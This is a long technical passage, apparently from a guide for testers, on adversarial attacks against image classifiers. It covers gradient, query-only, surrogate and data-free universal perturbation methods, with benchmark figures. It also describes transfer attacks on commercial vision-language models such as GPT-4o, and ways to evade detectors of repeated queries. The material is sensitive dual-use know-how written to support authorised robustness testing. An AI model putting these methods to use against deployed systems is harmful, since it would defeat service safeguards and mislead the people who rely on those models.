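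1. Remove the budget. With no limit on the change, a working attack should succeed on every image, since it could replace a stop sign with a picture of something else. Anything below 100% means that the search is broken.
2. Raise the budget gradually. Success should rise with it.
3. Compare one step with many. If FGSM beats PGD at the same budget, PGD is being led astray.
4. Compare with attacks that don't use the target's gradient, such as Square Attack or inputs crafted on a surrogate. They have less information and should not do better.
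5. Where the gradient search failed, sample 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random sampling should not find what the gradient missed.
6. Add steps and restarts until the result stops changing.
7. Read the code of the defence and write an attack for it in particular.

Software can do some of this. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing framework that screens a model before the main attacks, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. The last check is the hardest to automate, but it suits a tester without the training data well because it requires only the weights and the code that runs them.

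### The best current scores

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains a public ranking of defended image classifiers. It tests every model with AutoAttack and also records the lowest score anyone has obtained with an attack adapted to that model. The attacks start from held-out test images, so they don't themselves use the training data.

| Dataset | Budget (largest change to any number) | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
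|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes. The ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and was measured under AutoAttack alone. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can change a pixel value of 120, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to anything from 112 to 128.

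For comparison, an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.0% after the attack. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues classifies 44.04% correctly after the attack. Robustness has improved since 2018, but the best model still fails on about one image in four under changes that most people would struggle to see. Training it also took an additional 300 million synthetic images.

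These numbers are upper limits that a stronger attack can lower. For example, one network on the CIFAR-10 list uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a finished network's internal values. This is similar to the rounding in the example above. The network has the highest score on the list under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but BPDA lowers it to 73.10%, below the current leader. Another CIFAR-10 model drops from 72.08% to 68.94%, and RobustBench records a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% for a model on the CIFAR-100 list. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% is probably a little too high.

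Larger drops occur further down the list. One network with an unusual final block scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but inputs crafted against the simpler model it was based on lowered its score to 64.20%. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE, which clearly shows the value of the fourth and sixth checks. Four published defences on the list score below 2%.

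Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.59 points on the main CIFAR-10 list and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of the matches used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, so the CIFAR averages are approximate. All the ImageNet matches were exact. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the scores above are the best on that ranking, but someone may have done better elsewhere.

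A buyer will usually be testing a network that nobody has hardened against attack, and AutoAttack defeats nearly all such networks, so its results do little to distinguish them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared many image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly every ordinary model below 10% accuracy. Its main results therefore use a milder mix of FGSM and PGD, which still separates the models. A tester can also compare networks by the smallest change that fools each one, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, since two networks that both score 0% at 8/255 may need changes of very different sizes.

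### Controlling the whole ranking

A search engine or a medical triage tool may act on a ranked list rather than just the top answer, so a tester may want to know whether a small change to the input can dictate the list. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) describes RisingAttacK, a white-box attack from North Carolina State University. It tries to make a network rank K chosen wrong classes first, in a chosen order, with as small a change as possible.

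The attack computes a separate input gradient for each relevant logit and stacks them into a matrix, the Jacobian. The logits are roughly linear near the current image, so each requirement ("car above tree", "tree above table") becomes a linear inequality. A standard matrix decomposition finds the directions in the image that affect these rankings. For K = 30 there are at most 180 such directions, while the image has about 150,000 pixel values. With so few directions, ordinary solvers quickly find the smallest combination that meets all the inequalities. The attack caps the most extreme 0.5% of the pixel changes, updates the image and repeats. Until it succeeds, it looks for the smallest change to the current image; after that, it tries to reduce the total distance from the seed.

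With only two classes, there is one inequality and one direction, so the method without its refinements gives the change (−0.06, +0.12) found above for the two-input network.

Paniagua and colleagues tested four pretrained ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images that all four classified correctly, using five random target lists per image for each list length K. They compared RisingAttacK with QuadAttacK, an earlier attack by the same group. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, and with 60 steps, RisingAttacK imposed a full list of 30 classes in 66% of attempts, compared with 21% for QuadAttacK. Its largest pixel change averaged 0.051, compared with 0.135 for QuadAttacK, but this was still above 8/255 (0.031), which the researchers treat as the limit of what people can't see. For lists of up to 20 classes, the average stayed below that limit on ResNet-50.

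The claim that RisingAttacK "consistently" beats its predecessor, QuadAttacK, needs more caution. It rests on a measure the researchers devised, which multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of change sizes. On ViT-B, one of the four networks, using 60 steps and lists of five, RisingAttacK succeeded 57% of the time and QuadAttacK 99.8%. The measure still favored RisingAttacK by a factor of 1.76 because its successful changes were smaller. The paper warns that sizes are comparable only when success rates are similar. An attack that succeeds on fewer images may have succeeded only on the easy ones.

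For a single target class, both attacks succeed almost every time on ResNet-50, and RisingAttacK takes about 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 5.3 for the other attack. For lists of 30 target classes on ViT-B, RisingAttacK is slower, taking 43 seconds compared with 5. The main experiments did not include adversarially trained networks, so they provide little evidence about whether RisingAttacK would lower the scores on RobustBench. NC State University (2025) reports that the team has released the code so that other researchers can test networks with it.

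### Whether tiny changes matter

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that almost nobody who wants to defeat a real system would work this way. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer or video pirate has to keep the content usable, but doesn't need to make it indistinguishable from the original. An attacker who can choose any input may look for ordinary ones that the model already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic case in which an attacker would need an imperceptible change, and found no compelling one.

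The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that testing small changes puts an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If a network keeps 40% accuracy when each pixel may move by 8/255, it keeps at most 40% against an attacker who can make other changes as well. But a high score at 8/255 gives no assurance about a cropped, rotated or half-covered sign. RobustBench gives further reasons for studying small changes, including that the resulting networks can be easier to interpret and can transfer better to new tasks. Those are reasons to build robust networks, but they don't answer the objection about security.

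Their objection applies most to a developer who presents robust accuracy as a measure of security. It applies less to a tester looking for defects, because a network that changes its answer over an invisible difference is wrong whether or not anyone would exploit the error. Still, if a test report contained only results at 8/255, a buyer would learn little from it about how people are likely to attack the product.

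The tester can use the same gradients for more realistic tests by changing the budget. For a sticker, the pixels under it may take any value and all others must stay as they are, so the projection undoes every change outside the sticker's area. To make the sticker work when photographed, the tester averages the gradient over many simulated positions, angles and lighting conditions. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printable patch made this way that caused a network to label a banana as a toaster when the patch was beside the fruit. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports a test with black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

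## Testing through queries alone

A tester who lacks the weights can still send inputs and read the answers. If the answers include scores, the tester can estimate the gradient from them. If the answers are only labels, the tester can trace the boundary between right and wrong answers. In either case, the tester can also train a surrogate model on the target's answers and attack that instead. The first two approaches need only one real example, the seed input.

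### Estimating the gradient from scores

The two-input network from the previous section scores the seed a = 0.50, b = 0.40 at 0.30. A tester who can't see the weights can move each number up and down by 0.01 and read the score each time.

| a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The slope for a is (0.31 − 0.29) / 0.02 = 1, and the slope for b is (0.28 − 0.32) / 0.02 = −2. These four queries give the gradient (1, −2), so projected gradient descent can continue as if the weights were known. The method needs precise scores. If the service rounded scores to one decimal place, all four would be 0.3 and the estimated gradient would be (0, 0).

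In general, the estimate for input number i is

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ changes only number i. This takes two queries per number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so one gradient costs 301,056 queries, and a search with 20 steps needs about six million. In 2019 Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, which works out at nearly three hours per gradient.

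Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the approach practical by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. Their attack minimises an objective like Carlini and Wagner's, but with the logarithms of the class probabilities in place of the hidden logits. Each step uses 256 queries to estimate the slope for 128 values and updates only those values.

The tester also searches over fewer numbers by looking for a coarse noise picture of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) and enlarging it to fit the image. If that fails, the tester moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels, concentrating on the regions where earlier changes were largest, usually around the main object.

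On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO fooled Google's Inception-v3 network 88.9% of the time, compared with 100% for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. ZOO's changes to the images were about three times as large, and it used up to 384,000 queries per image. A targeted search can take far more. ZOO needed 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries, before it first made the network label a bagel as a grand piano.

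### Random directions instead of single pixels

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* cut the cost by changing all the numbers at once, using a technique called natural evolution strategies. The tester draws a random direction u, queries the network a small step σ forwards and backwards along it, and gets the slope in that direction. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging over n directions gives the estimate:

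ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

Here P is the score of the class of interest. On the two-input network, P falls by 1 per unit along the direction (1, 1) and rises by 3 per unit along (1, −1). The average of −1·(1, 1) and 3·(1, −1) is (1, −2), which is the exact gradient of P.

With two numbers this saves no queries, since it also takes four. It saves queries on large images because the tester can stop after a few directions and accept a rough estimate. With 50 random directions and 150,528 numbers, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(50/150,528), or 0.018. For a single random direction, the cosine is typically about 0.0026 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. Over many steps, the irrelevant parts of the estimates tend to cancel, while the useful parts add up.

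The researchers tested this attack on an Inception-v3 network, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a random target class for each, and a budget of ε = 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Because the network's input images are 299 by 299 pixels, estimating a single gradient one number at a time would require 536,406 queries, about 46 times the attack's median.

### Square Attack's random search

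Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe how the gradient-free part of AutoAttack works. It relies only on whether the last change helped:

1. Cover the seed image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by the full budget ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the seed.
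3. Query the network. Keep the square if it reduces the right class's lead over the next best class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the answer is wrong.

On a 224-pixel image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the search fooled ResNet-50 on every ImageNet test image that the network had classified correctly. It took 73 queries on average, and half the images needed 11 or fewer. For another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone were often enough to fool it. These searches accepted any wrong answer, unlike the targeted ones above.

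Changing pixels in solid squares took an average of 73 queries, compared with 401 when the same number of pixels were changed at scattered positions, with the sign of each change chosen independently. Image networks process a picture with small filters that each cover a patch of neighbouring pixels, and a solid square fills more of those patches than any other shape of the same area.

Query-only attacks can occasionally do better than gradient-based ones. On one adversarially trained digit network, the best white-box attack had reduced robust accuracy to 93.33%, and Square Attack reduced it to 92.58%, using up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image.

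### Following the boundary with labels only

A small change to an input can flip the network's label only if the input is close to the decision boundary. Label-only searches therefore start from an input that the network already labels differently from the seed, even if the two look nothing alike, and move it toward the seed.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which searches by trial and error for a misclassified input close to the seed. It starts from random noise that the network doesn't assign to the seed's class. Each round takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the seed, and then a small step towards the seed. If the label is still wrong, the new point replaces the old one. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the boundary is too curved for steps of that size, and the attack shortens them.

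The final changes were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks. But on ResNet-50 the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while Carlini and Wagner's attack ran the network 16,000 times forwards and 16,000 times backwards. Finding a change that is hard to see, but not as small as possible, takes far fewer queries. The attack also fooled two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top label. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

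The Boundary Attack wastes information, because it learns nothing from a rejected step except to stay where it is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate a direction. Each round has three stages:

1. Search the line between the current wrong input and the seed, halving the interval each time, until the input lies almost on the boundary.
2. Query many tiny random steps from that point. Count a direction as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and average the signed directions.
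3. Jump along this average, halving the jump until the label is wrong, and begin again.

The two-input network shows why this works. Suppose the tester starts from (0.3, 0.6), which the network labels B. Repeatedly halving the interval between this point and the seed leads to the boundary at (0.4, 0.5), a Euclidean distance of 0.141 from the seed. The tester then tries eight tiny steps from there in evenly spaced directions. Four give A and four give B. Adding the B directions and subtracting the A directions gives (−2, 4.83), which is about four degrees off the true direction towards B, (−1, 2). After one jump and another search along the line, the distance is 0.135, and the smallest possible is 0.134.

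On real images, the attack uses 100 random directions in the first round and more in later rounds. The next table gives the median distance it reached on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network. For scale, shifting every number in such a photograph by 0.01 gives a distance of 3.9.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
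| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

When HopSkipJump targeted a particular wrong label, its median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95. The earlier label-only method in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* computed a substitute score by adding random noise to many copies of the current image and counting how often the model still returned the target label. It succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but used a median of 2.7 million queries. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price Clarifai charged for one of its services in 2018, that would cost about $6,500 for one image.

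Later work has kept reducing the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two candidate directions by testing both at a single well-chosen distance, without finding exactly where either one crosses the boundary. If only one gives a wrong label at that distance, that direction is better. The researchers report that the method clearly outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks.

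### Training a surrogate from the target's answers

All of these searches start over for each seed. Training a surrogate to imitate the target takes queries up front, but once the imitation is good enough, the tester can use the surrogate's weights to craft any number of inputs by gradient. Each input then needs one query to check whether it transfers to the target.

Training a good network usually takes tens of thousands of labelled examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided having to collect that many by growing a training set from very few pictures and having the target label them. Their main target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and after 36 hours MetaMind returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy.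 They could not see its design or weights, and it answered queries with labels only.

They then played the part of an outsider who had never seen the 50,000 digits:

1. Collect a few pictures. One run used 150 digits from the held-out test data. Another used 100 digits that the researchers drew themselves on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose a design for the surrogate. They picked a standard network for images.
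3. Ask the target to label every picture in the set.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. For each picture, compute how the surrogate's score for the assigned label changes with each pixel. Move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises this score, and add the result to the set as a new picture.
6. Return to step 3 with the larger set.

In symbols, the set after round ρ grows to

S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

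where Õ(x) is the target's label for x, J_F(x)[Õ(x)] is the gradient of the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is the step of 0.1. The new pictures lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, and there the target's labels reveal most about its boundaries. The set doubles each time, so six rounds from the 100 drawn digits cost 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. By the same formula, the run with 150 digits cost 9,600.

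The surrogates were mediocre classifiers, with accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%. Even so, when the researchers altered 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, using gradients from the first surrogate alone, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them. It misclassified 78.72% when they used the surrogate built from the trackpad digits. The researchers judged that people could still read the altered digits.

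The trackpad run is more informative for a tester without the training data, because its only real examples were proxy data. Both runs started from some real examples. When the researchers started from random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for.

They repeated the experiment on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries and a very simple surrogate, a logistic regression, the misclassification rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which helps to explain its higher rate. To slow the doubling, they extended only a random sample of the pictures in later rounds. Together with a step that periodically changed direction, this gave rates above 91% on both services with 2,000 queries.

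Traffic signs were harder. Against a network that sorted signs into 43 types, surrogates built from a starting set of 500 or 1,000 real pictures produced inputs that fooled it 64% to 69% of the time at ε = 0.3. The surrogate that started with 500 pictures was the least accurate, at 60.12%, but its inputs fooled the network about as often as the others' or more often. A surrogate's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for testing.

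### Why crafted inputs transfer

If two networks agree on the sign of every gradient entry, the fast gradient sign method changes an input in the same way for both. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs for their surrogates and a target over 10,000 digits and found them strongly correlated. A standard measure of dependence was at least 61,403 for the surrogates, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. The signs agreed most in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and the agreement grew as the surrogate trained.

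Even slight agreement helps. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, the ideal change raised the score by 1.0 and a random one typically moved it by 0.01. If a surrogate gets 60% of the signs right, 6,000 inputs push the score up and 4,000 push it down, so the net rise is 0.2, a fifth of the ideal effect but 20 times the typical random one. One possible explanation for the correlation is the fragile features that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed, since networks that rely on the same invisible patterns would tend to have similar gradients.

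The surrogate's design affected the transfer rate. On a local copy of the digit task, a surrogate with exactly the target's design had a transfer rate of 75.74% at ε = 0.4. Other designs with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, had rates of 61% to 66%, and designs without them had rates of 43% to 54%.

Inputs made from a surrogate also work against networks with masked gradients. One digit classifier was trained on crafted inputs with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, inputs made from its own gradient fooled it only 10.12% of the time, but inputs made from a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. Its own gradient was therefore misleading, by the fourth check in the previous section. The surrogate's inputs fooled a network trained with ε = 0.3 only 1.31% of the time, so that network really was more resistant.

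Chen and colleagues got weaker results from the same method when they compared it with ZOO. They started from 150 held-out images and gave the surrogate the same design as the target. On digits, the surrogate's inputs fooled the target 40.6% of the time even at ε = 0.4, while ZOO succeeded every time. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong digit, the rates were at most 26.74% for the surrogate and 98.9% for ZOO. The researchers had an interest in showing that direct estimation was better, and their target was a different network from MetaMind's. Still, the results suggest that 84.24% is not typical and that surrogates are a poor choice when the attack needs a particular wrong answer.

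### Surrogates with no real examples

Random noise failed as a starting point because the surrogate can learn nothing useful from most of it. In 2020 two groups replaced it with a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into pictures, which need not look like anything recognizable. The surrogate learns to copy the target's outputs on these pictures, while the generator learns to produce pictures on which the two models' outputs still differ. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to find new differences.

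DaST, by Zhou and colleagues, added a rule that makes the generator cover all the classes, so that the surrogate isn't trained on only a few of them. They reported that a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure service misclassified 98.35% of the inputs crafted on their surrogate. Training the generator requires knowing how the target's output changes with the picture, which can't be calculated directly because the target's weights are hidden. *Data-Free Model Extraction*, by Truong and colleagues, estimated this by querying the target with pictures shifted in random directions, much as natural evolution strategies do.

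Truong and colleagues' surrogates reached 99% of the target's accuracy on photographed house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. At Clarifai's old price, 20 million queries would cost about $48,000. Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries, starting from 100 hand-drawn digits. Digits are a simpler task and their surrogate was much less accurate, so the query counts aren't directly comparable, but a tester who can photograph or draw even a few ordinary examples should do so. A tester with a data-free surrogate also still needs a seed, unless failures on unrecognisable pictures are enough.

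### Transfer to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Outsiders can't get gradients from commercial models, and training a full imitation would be far too expensive. Testers instead use public image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. They alter the seed image until the encoder's numbers for it resemble those for a different picture, and hope the commercial model will also answer as if it had been given that other picture.

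In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% with this approach against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since replaced. They used several encoders at once and matched random crops of the altered picture rather than the whole, which puts recognisable detail into the change. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the altered picture resembled a description of the picture it was made to match, a looser standard than a wrong label. The result still shows that a surrogate need not perform the same task as the target model, as long as it represents pictures in a similar way.

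### Services that watch for repeated queries

A search through queries is easy to notice because it sends hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one picture. Chen and colleagues noted in the HopSkipJump paper that a service could treat this as fraud and filter it out. A detector for such queries stores a compact fingerprint of each one and blocks an account, or refuses to answer, when too many fingerprints are alike.

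These detectors stop standard attacks better than attacks adapted to evade them. In 2023 Feng and colleagues modified six common query attacks to first measure how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then choose their steps accordingly. Against recent detectors, the success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on several datasets. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could more simply spread the queries over many accounts. An authorised tester should ask the provider to switch the detector off for one set of tests and leave it on for another. Otherwise the detector could block a search that would have exposed a fragile network, and the report would overstate the network's robustness.

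### When a query search finds nothing

A failing input found through queries is as good as one found from the weights, since anyone can send it again and see the wrong answer. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran four query attacks on the same adversarially trained digit network, with the same Euclidean budget of 2.5 and 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
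|---|---|
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

A tester who had tried only SignHunter would have judged the network very robust, because that attack tests only the corners of a small box inside the permitted region, and the failures lay elsewhere. White-box access would not have fully solved this either, since projected gradient descent with 100 restarts still left accuracy at 36.0%.

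Too few queries can also make a network look more robust than it is. When HopSkipJump minimised the largest change to any pixel value on ImageNet, the median size of that change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a tester would have found that more than half the images survived 1,000 queries but fewer than half survived 5,000. A report of a query-only result therefore needs to include the name of the attack, the number of queries per image and the number of restarts. Like a gradient-based score, the result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

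## Making tests from the model with no real examples

Almost every search described so far altered a seed input. A tester without a seed can still build a perturbation to add to real pictures later, or generate whole test pictures. Researchers call these methods "data-free", though many of them use real data at some stage.

### Universal perturbations made from images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes a network fail on most of the inputs that receive it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such changes for six ImageNet classifiers. Their method needs pictures:

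1. Collect a set of images and start with a blank perturbation v. The researchers used 10,000 images from the training data, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes.
2. Add v to the first image. If this already changes the network's answer, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest further change that takes the image across the boundary of its class, and add that change to v.
4. Bring v back inside the budget.
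5. Work through the set repeatedly until v changes the answer on the desired share of images.

The method ignores the correct labels and checks only whether each answer changes. With pixel changes limited to 10 on the 0–255 scale, it reached fooling rates between 77.8% and 93.7% on 50,000 held-out images. The network assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes, which the researchers suggest occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

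### Overloading the layers instead

Without pictures, a tester can't check whether an answer changes. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, therefore looked for a perturbation that makes the network's internal units respond as strongly as possible when the perturbation is the only input. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, refined the idea into a method called GD-UAP, which minimises

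Loss = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖₂ · ‖l₂(δ)‖₂ · … · ‖l_K(δ)‖₂ ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here lᵢ(δ) is the list of outputs from layer i when the network receives δ, ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length, and K is the number of layers. Fast Feature Fool used each layer's average output instead of this length. Both methods multiply these values across layers because this worked better than adding them. With a product, doubling any layer's value lowers the loss by log 2, so a layer with small outputs counts as much as one with large outputs.

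The two-input network from earlier has a single layer with two units, max(0, 2a − b) and max(0, a + b − 0.6). With ε = 0.12, the perturbation alone can't switch on the second unit, because a + b is at most 0.24. The first unit responds most to (+0.12, −0.12), so the search selects that perturbation. Adding it to the input (0.38, 0.52), which the network labels B, gives (0.50, 0.40), which it labels A. Adding it to (0.50, 0.40) only strengthens the A classification, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.66. Pushing every input towards the same class is a serious limitation with two classes, but it hardly matters with 1,000, where nearly every picture belongs to some other class.

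In a deep network, the false responses of one layer become the input of the next, and the disturbance grows with depth. Mopuri and colleagues measured this in VGG-16 by comparing the numbers that enter the final layer before and after the change. Random noise within the budget shifted them by 0.06% and changed 8.6% of the answers, while the crafted perturbation shifted them by 87% and changed 45.5%. They also found that the network doesn't simply add its response to δ to its response to the picture, as a linear function would, but the method only needs the two effects to be correlated, and they strongly are.

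The search itself goes as follows:

1. Fill δ with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Run δ through the network and record the outputs of the convolutional layers, which extract visual features.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and update δ.
4. Clip any value outside the range from −10 to 10.
5. When the share of pixels stuck at the limit stops growing, halve every value. This keeps the pattern but gives later updates room to work.
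6. Every few hundred rounds, add δ to 1,000 ordinary photographs and measure the fooling rate. Stop when it no longer improves, and keep the best version.

The sixth step uses real pictures, though not from the training data. Mopuri and colleagues took them from Pascal VOC, another public collection.

The toy example also shows a weakness in the loss. The second unit stays off throughout the search but is on for ordinary inputs such as (0.5, 0.4). Similarly, a real network receives values between −10 and 10 during the search but between 0 and 255 in use. Mopuri and colleagues corrected this by adding δ to random noise that has the same mean as the training data and a spread that puts 99.9% of values between 0 and 255. A downloaded image classifier often comes with the mean, because users have to subtract it from each picture before running the network.

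### Fooling rates and the value of real images

The table gives each perturbation's fooling rate, in per cent, on the network it was made for. All the crafted perturbations had the same budget and were tested on the same 50,000 held-out ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP | GD-UAP with mean and range | Original method, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
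| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | – | 29.8 | 37.3 | 84.0 |

Knowing the mean and range adds between 2 and 24 percentage points. Without that information, GD-UAP did slightly worse than its predecessor on the two larger VGG networks, so changing the loss was not clearly an improvement. The deepest network, ResNet-152, resisted the data-free perturbations far better than the one made from images. A tester who had tried only GD-UAP would have wrongly thought ResNet-152 was by far the most robust of the six networks.

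With 500 images to work from, the original method fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30% of pictures. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), puts its rate at about 50% for ImageNet networks with 2,000 images. The original method would therefore probably need between 2,000 and 10,000 training images to match GD-UAP's 58.6% on GoogLeNet. On ResNet-152, it probably needs 2,000 or fewer to fool the network more often than GD-UAP does.

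The original method also needs images that resemble the training data. Mopuri and Garg ran it on GoogLeNet with 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet pictures. Its fooling rate fell to 28.2%, half that of Fast Feature Fool with no pictures. When Mopuri and colleagues gave it random noise in the right range, the rate was 10.6%, about the same as not searching. A tester who has only loosely related photographs may well do better to search without them.

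Fast Feature Fool is also faster, taking about two minutes on GoogLeNet, compared with nearly four hours for the original method on the same hardware. Because the loss doesn't depend on classes, the approach works on networks that don't classify. Mopuri and colleagues applied GD-UAP to a network that estimates how far away each part of a street scene is. The share of pixels with an acceptable estimate fell from 82.9% to 68.8%, or to 46.0% when the search used the mean and range. Random noise barely changed the share.

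Simple processing before the network can make these perturbations less effective. An edge-preserving smoothing filter cut the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 71.4% to 21.5%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 69.7% to 60.3%. A tester should therefore try the perturbation on both the bare network and the whole product, including any compression or resizing.

### A newer method, and targets the tester has never seen

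Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a network classifies a half-finished perturbation, and regions of it, as if they were pictures of objects. DenseNet-121 labelled one perturbation "safe" and labelled regions of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, uses such regions in place of the missing photographs. It adds random noise to the current perturbation, cuts out ten regions at random and enlarges each to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles them and adjusts the perturbation to drive up the activations in the network's layers when it is added to these images. It gives more weight to regions on which the perturbation has had little effect so far.

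This closed much of the gap on deep networks. On ResNet-152, PSP-UAP had a fooling rate of 85.7%, compared with 73.2% for the next best data-free method and 46.0% for GD-UAP in the same comparison. SGA-UAP, a recent method that uses the training data, reached 94.0%, and it beat PSP-UAP on all five networks when the tester had the target's weights.

The order can reverse when perturbations are tested on a different network from the one used to make them. Lee and colleagues made perturbations on ResNet-152 and tested them on four other networks. PSP-UAP's perturbations fooled those networks more often than SGA-UAP's, by 7 to 12 percentage points. When the perturbations were made on GoogLeNet, however, SGA-UAP did better on three of the four networks tested. All nine networks in the study are convolutional, so the results are weak evidence about vision transformers, which process images differently.

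Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, considered a target that the tester has never seen. Developers often fine-tune a public network, meaning they train it further on their own pictures, and the finished network keeps much of the public network's way of representing images. Huan and colleagues therefore attack the public network. They alter an ordinary picture in ten small steps to move that network's logits as far as possible from their original values, giving the largest logits the most weight. The public network's classes needn't match the target's.

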